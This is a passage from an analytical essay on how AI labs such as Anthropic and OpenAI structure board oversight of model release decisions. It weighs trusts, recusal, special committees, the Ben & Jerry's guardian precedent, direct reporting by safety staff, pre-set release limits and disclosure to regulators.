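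Anthropic gave its reasons for this power when it announced the trust. It called the trust an experiment and said such a design is rarely right on the first try. It also said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues likewise describe the stockholders' power as a failsafe against the trustees. In 2024, a company lawyer said that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares and could not count toward a supermajority.

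These arguments have some force. A self-appointing group of five can also make bad appointments, and if nobody could correct them, the effects might last for decades. But a trust that 60% of stockholders can abolish is much weaker than one that only 90% can. Because Anthropic refused to publish the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the power to abolish the trust was a safeguard for emergencies or an easy way for stockholders to escape its control.

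Since the listing, the founders and employees seem to have more influence than outside investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive "Class E" shares, which let them vote on a few matters but have no financial value.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the founders and employees want. Many of them probably joined Anthropic because they cared about AI risk, and they might defend its mission against trustees who had lost interest in it. They also know more about the models than any outside investor. But the founders, and probably many employees, also own stock in the company. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023 and helped bring back Sam Altman by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could help overrule the people who oversee their company without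 making such a threat.

Critics also complained that the trust was slow to use its power over the board. Under the schedule reported in 2024, the trust could elect three of five directors from November 2024. Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until April 2026, and Kreps left about five weeks later. Anthropic still kept its original promise of a majority within four years of 2023. The delay is a reason to doubt that the trustees were eager to take control, although they may have been looking for suitable people or content with the existing directors.

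The third complaint was secrecy, and it was fair until recently. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly four days later, so outsiders can now check the rules, but it did so only when it wanted to sell shares to the public.

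The best argument for the trust is that its power no longer depends on a promise. It can replace four directors, and those directors could replace the chief executive. Investors can't dilute its share by buying more stock. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares, and Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. KSL reports that even if someone uncommitted to the mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose.

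Directors who put safety ahead of profit also have some legal protection. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a suit by stockholders of another PBC, who claimed that a committee had breached its duties in handling a financing. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could not overcome the law's protection for informed and disinterested directors. The case was not about safety, but it should reassure a director who fears a lawsuit over a costly delay.

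Business partners can still pressure Anthropic without any votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If delaying a release threatened such a target, the directors would have to weigh the danger of the release against losing money the company might need. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could probably afford a short delay. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would make a long delay much harder to afford.

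It is therefore too strong to call the trust powerless, at least since the listing. Its main power, replacing directors, might eventually change who runs Anthropic, but it is a poor way to get three more weeks of testing for a model due out on Friday. For that, the trustees would need directors who were already willing to insist on the testing.

The trustees' independence also depends on more than their finances, since a trustee with no stock can still admire the founders. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees have since helped choose their successors after hearing from the company. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". But the chief executive no longer fills most of the board himself, which removes one of the main ways friendly boards form.

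### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's public record consists almost entirely of appointments. Neither the trustees nor the directors they elected are publicly known to have delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard. Anthropic does publish a commentary from the trust in its yearly mission report, such as the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026).

The lack of a known case only weakly suggests that the trust has had no effect. Outsiders learned that OpenAI's safety committee had requested two delays only because its chair testified in a lawsuit, and Anthropic's directors have faced no comparable questioning. Managers might also prepare more careful safety reports because they know whom the directors answer to. But the public record would look much the same if the trust had done nothing beyond filling seats, so there is no good basis yet for saying that it has made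 Anthropic's releases safer.

### A lab without such a body

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and has no similar trust or controlling nonprofit. If Musk recused himself from a decision about a model, that would remove his vote, but none of the remaining directors would have been chosen by a body with a public mission, and they would have the ordinary reasons to care about shareholders' returns. At Anthropic, the remaining directors might have the same reasons if they owned stock, but most of them would have been chosen by people who owned none.

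## What would protect safety decisions better, and at what cost?

Recusal as labs usually practise it protects the board's vote and sometimes its discussion. People with a stake can still influence all four other stages of a release decision. The table lists seven remedies that protect more of the decision.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller recusal under written and logged rules | The evidence, options and discussion, as well as the vote | The board loses what the recused person knows |
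| A separate committee with its own lawyers and staff | The options, discussion and vote, and the evidence if its staff can check the tests | Money, time and some safe releases held back |
| Selling the holdings or placing them in trust | Every stage, but only against that one financial motive | Fewer people willing to serve |
| Directors who sit only on the mission body | The discussion and the vote | Less knowledge of the company, and few ways to remove a bad director |
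| Safety staff who report directly to the board | The agenda and the evidence | Unchecked claims and friction with managers |
| Release limits fixed in advance | The options and the vote | Limits that turn out to be wrong |
| Disclosure to regulators | Monitoring, and the vote too if the report comes before the release | Risk to secrets, and work for overstretched officials |

### Stricter recusal, and what the board loses

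Written rules kept Larry Ellison away from the people working on Oracle's purchase of NetSuite. Adding a log would record every contact between the recused person and anyone working on the decision. At Mindbody, the chief executive broke the committee's guidelines, and the directors found out too late. He could have lied in a log, but bankers and employees who had to record the same calls might have exposed him. The evidence for such rules comes from a few court cases, none of which tested a log.

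The larger drawback is lost expertise. Suppose two of a board's seven directors run the company, know the model well and always vote to release it. Each of the other five has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the release should wait if they learn what those two know, and a 60% chance if they don't. The table shows how often the board would reach the right decision, assuming the five vote independently.

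| What the two insiders do | When the release should wait | When it should go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Share their knowledge and vote | 53% | 97% |
| Leave without sharing their knowledge | 68% | 68% |
| Share their knowledge, then leave | 84% | 84% |

Excluding the insiders entirely makes this board better at stopping dangerous models. But if half of all releases should wait, the board is right 68% of the time without the insiders and 75% of the time with them. It does best when the insiders share what they know but don't vote.

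That depends on the insiders answering honestly. If they slant their account so much that the other five directors judge dangerous models no better than a coin toss would, the board stops only half of those models, fewer than if the insiders had said nothing. A sensible compromise is to have the insiders answer factual questions in writing, without recommending a decision, and to let the staff who ran the tests correct them. Outside experts could provide some of the insiders' knowledge, although they would need time to learn about the model.

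None of this solves the problem of a chief executive with a standing conflict, who can't avoid the staff and still run the company.

### What buyout committees achieve

The best evidence on separate committees comes from freezeouts, in which a controlling shareholder buys out the other shareholders. The buyer usually dominates the board that should bargain against it, so the board appoints a special committee of independent directors to negotiate.

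*The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) examined 146 freezeouts of Delaware companies announced between 2001 and 2013. The study can compare special committees in stronger and weaker positions, but it can't show what happens without a committee, because nearly all the deals had one. In a merger, the committee could block the deal, and a court would ask whether the terms were entirely fair. In a tender offer, the buyer went straight to the shareholders, the committee could only make a recommendation, and courts were much more deferential.

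Before a court ruling in 2005, buyers raised their first offer by an average of 20% in mergers and 9% in tender offers. At those averages, a first offer of $20 a share would rise to $24 in a merger and $21.80 in a tender offer. *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs*, an earlier paper by Subramanian that covers many of the same deals, also found that controlling shareholders paid less in tender offers. But buyers chose which form to use, and a buyer who expected hard bargaining may have started low.

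In the 2005 ruling, Judge Leo Strine suggested that courts should treat both forms alike and defer only when both a committee and a majority of the minority shareholders had approved the deal. His suggestion wasn't binding, but afterward the gap between the two forms was no longer statistically significant. The committee's formal role in tender offers had not changed, so the prospect of a court examining the deal probably gave it more bargaining power. This conclusion is tentative because the sample contains only 37 tender offers.

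Bates, Lemmon and Linck found in *Shareholder wealth effects and bid negotiation in freeze-out deals* that minority shareholders received more than their proportional share of the gains when a buyer announced its bid, and that they and their representatives had significant bargaining power.

In a later case, Strine (2013) applied his test to a merger. A holding company owned by the financier Ronald Perelman had 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered $24 a share for the rest. It promised at the outset to go ahead only if both a special committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved. The committee chose its own lawyers and financial advisers and met eight times in three months.

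After that ruling, most controlling shareholders who proposed mergers accepted both conditions. *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (Restrepo, 2018) found that adding the shareholder vote did not increase minority shareholders' gains, and that the share of failed deals did not rise significantly. Restrepo warns that the sample is small and that buyers could choose whether to accept the conditions. The result still gives reason to doubt that a lab gains much by adding a second approving body to a committee that already works.

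A safety committee could adopt most of the terms Perelman's company agreed to. It could be set up before anyone proposes a launch date, hire its own lawyers and testers, and hold a veto that managers have accepted in advance. But a judge is unlikely to ask whether a release was "entirely fair" to the public, as a judge could with a buyout. If buyout committees are effective because of the threat of a lawsuit, a safety committee with the same powers will be less effective.

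Subramanian has also warned that a committee's power to block mergers may deter some deals that would create value. A safety committee would similarly hold back some safe models, and three months of meetings would be a long delay for a lab whose rivals kept releasing models.

### A committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen propose in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that states amend their corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup, modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees at listed companies. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or elsewhere in the private sector. It would carry out safety audits, recommend compliance rules to the board and hold managers to them. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would burden startups that need all their money to build models,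 but they think the danger justifies the cost.

The proposal would require more expertise than OpenAI does, since only two of the five members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are AI researchers. But it doesn't mention the power to halt a release, which the SSC already has. The proposed committee's recommendations would also go to the full board, so directors with stakes could vote on them.

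Independent experts may be hard to find as well, because someone who has worked at an AI lab may still own its shares. Fan and Nguyen suggest publishing a list of candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, whose members invest in startups. That would be convenient, but a group that represents investors shouldn't control the list of people who might delay those investors' returns.

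### Selling the shares

A director who sells her shares no longer has that financial reason to hurry a release, at any stage. A trust takes longer to have this effect. If a director puts $50 million of the lab's stock into a trust, she still knows what it holds, and a delay that cuts the share price by 4% costs her $2 million. Her incentive changes only when the trustee sells the stock and doesn't tell her what replaced it. While the lab is private, the trustee may struggle to find a buyer.

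The evidence that selling investments would protect safety decisions is indirect. Studies of FDA panels link some financial ties to biased votes, but none compares members' votes before and after they sold an investment.

Requiring directors to sell their financial stakes works best for outside directors. A lab could pay them in cash, though it would lose some good candidates to companies that offer stock. Selling works less well for founders, because a sale worth billions could alarm other investors and a founder without shares would still care about the company's success. Sam Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he would have to sell his holdings in other companies, and he would still have his job at OpenAI.

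### Directors without a seat on the company's board

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so they never have to weigh shareholders' returns against safety or vote for commercial plans that a safety decision might disrupt. Anthropic's trustees are also outside the company's board, but their main power is to choose directors. In both cases, being separate means knowing less about the business, so the separation works only if outsiders have a right to information and enough staff to use it.

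Fried and Reiter raise a different objection about "guardians", their term for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors can't remove guardians who are fully insulated, and no pay scheme can reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. Guardians may do too little, as most critics expect, or too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's.

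### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's, a politically progressive ice cream maker, in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an eleven-seat board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

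For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. In 2021, the board decided that Ben & Jerry's should not sell ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. That July, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022.

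At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. The directors' attempt to end his sales in Israel and the territories led Unilever to settle in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream there under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors endangered the investors by dismissing Altman, but he returned, and several safety-minded researchers later left. They favor a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the guardians. They accept that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried adds in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that even when such an arrangement works, it can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

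### Too much or too little?

The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter write that the company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period, while Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also released disappointing financial results around the time of the announcement. Its chief executive later said he would retire, and the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite for this mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor, but not ice cream. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

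It is also debatable whether the directors had too much power. Their decision backfired because Unilever could give the licensee what the board wanted to withhold, and OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave for Microsoft. In both cases, the guardians had enough power to start a conflict but not enough to win it. This supports Fried and Reiter's warning that guardians can damage their own mission, but it could equally be a reason to give them more power.

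The Ben & Jerry's directors did win some concessions. When they sued, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying Palestinian almonds or helping the farmers directly. The two sides then disputed whether Unilever had kept these promises. The directors' protection also proved weaker than it looked. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, and the new owner imposed a term limit that removed the board's chair and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

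Giving the committee a narrower job might reduce the risk. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli dispute fell outside Ben & Jerry's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainability and ingredients. A committee that can act only on testing, security and releases has less room to take up other causes, although many AI projects raise some safety question.

Above all, there are very few cases. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit. They count two of these as failures, and the third company is Anthropic. Even if the three were a random sample, two failures would be consistent with an underlying failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without a public crisis, so whether it counts as a failure depends on when someone looks.

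The more common view is that guardians do too little, because a company depends on its investors, business partners, founders and employees who own stock. Fried and Reiter quote Levine Schnur and Ofir, who call the influence of such directors "largely symbolic". The public record since 2023 fits this view somewhat better. OpenAI's committee has formally requested two delays, and Anthropic's trust and the directors it elected are not publicly known to have delayed anything. Either body may have done more in private.

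Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will go too far soon, partly because whoever chose them presumably expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. They worry more about what future directors might do decades from now. For the next few years, doing too little seems the greater danger, because a lab can end a mistaken three-month delay but can't recall a model whose weights are public. Making halts expire after a fixed period unless the committee renews them with written reasons would limit the damage from an overconfident committee and still let it act quickly. Dismissing a chief executive is harder to undo and needs more preparation.

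### A direct line from safety staff

Most of the remedies so far leave managers in control of what directors are told. If safety staff report to the board directly, managers can no longer decide alone which bad results the directors hear about. In the earlier example, managers passed on only half of the bad results, so directors who heard no bad news should still have put the chance of a dangerous flaw at 12%. If safety staff reported half of the bad results that managers held back, directors who heard no bad news should put that chance at about 8%.

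The medical guideline panel that put research methods specialists in charge of each chapter is a rough precedent, and Blue Bell's listeria outbreak shows the danger of having no regular reports. Neither case shows whether a direct reporting line would work at an AI lab.

Directors would also receive unverified claims. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman after reading a memo whose author had not checked some of its main accounts with the people involved. Safety staff can be wrong, dislike a manager or own stock themselves. The committee therefore needs someone to check their claims, and managers need a chance to reply before the directors act. The staff need protection too, because a formal right to contact the board does little for an employee whose manager can dismiss her for using it.

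### Limits set in advance

A lab can set the conditions for stopping a release before it knows which product they will delay. At that point no director has a particular launch to defend, and managers have a harder time presenting release as the only reasonable option. Later, the board only has to decide whether the model meets those conditions.

The weakness is that the lab can change the limit. Anthropic used to pause development of a model that it might classify as dangerous. In February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fried and Reiter, it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. The change is defensible, since a pause prevents less harm when a similar model is already available. But competition also makes a pause more damaging to the company, so the change weakened the limit in the situation where the company would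 most want to escape it. OpenAI had a different problem with Astra, because it had not yet written safeguard standards for the level of danger the model might have reached.

Limits would be more reliable if only the mission body could loosen them and if any change applied only to models whose training had not yet begun. But a lab might then have to hold back a safe model because a test that looked sensible a year ago now measures the wrong thing. The mission body could grant an exception, but it should publish its reasons, or exceptions could become routine.

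### Telling a regulator

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy, but its value depends on who is told. If a chief executive tells only his fellow directors about his stake, they have to work out how much to discount his advice. He may also feel freer to push his own view once he has warned them, a concern Cain, Loewenstein and Moore raised in 2005.

In an earlier example, the chief executive's honest opinion moved a director from 20% to 50% confidence that a model was safe. If he calls every model safe after disclosing his stake, his opinion carries no information, and she should stay at 20%. If she discounts it by only half, she will end up at 35%, and the disclosure will have left her worse informed than before.

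Besides discounting advice, a regulator can demand a lab's test results, compare them with other labs' results and question the people who ran the tests. To check a recusal, it would need the contact log, the papers the voting directors saw and a list of shareholdings. If it received these before a release, it could intervene in time. After the release, it could mainly punish the company or change the rules.

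This remedy also has drawbacks. Test results may reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model, and officials may lack the staff to read them. Fried and Reiter doubt that state attorneys general will always have the will, means or political influence to enforce OpenAI's commitments. They cite the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who notes that these offices are usually too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits adequately.

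But a regulator can apply the same rule to every lab. Fried and Reiter point out that careful directors at one or two companies may achieve little if less careful rivals take up the projects those directors abandon. A lab's board can delay only its own models, however well it handles its conflicts of interest.
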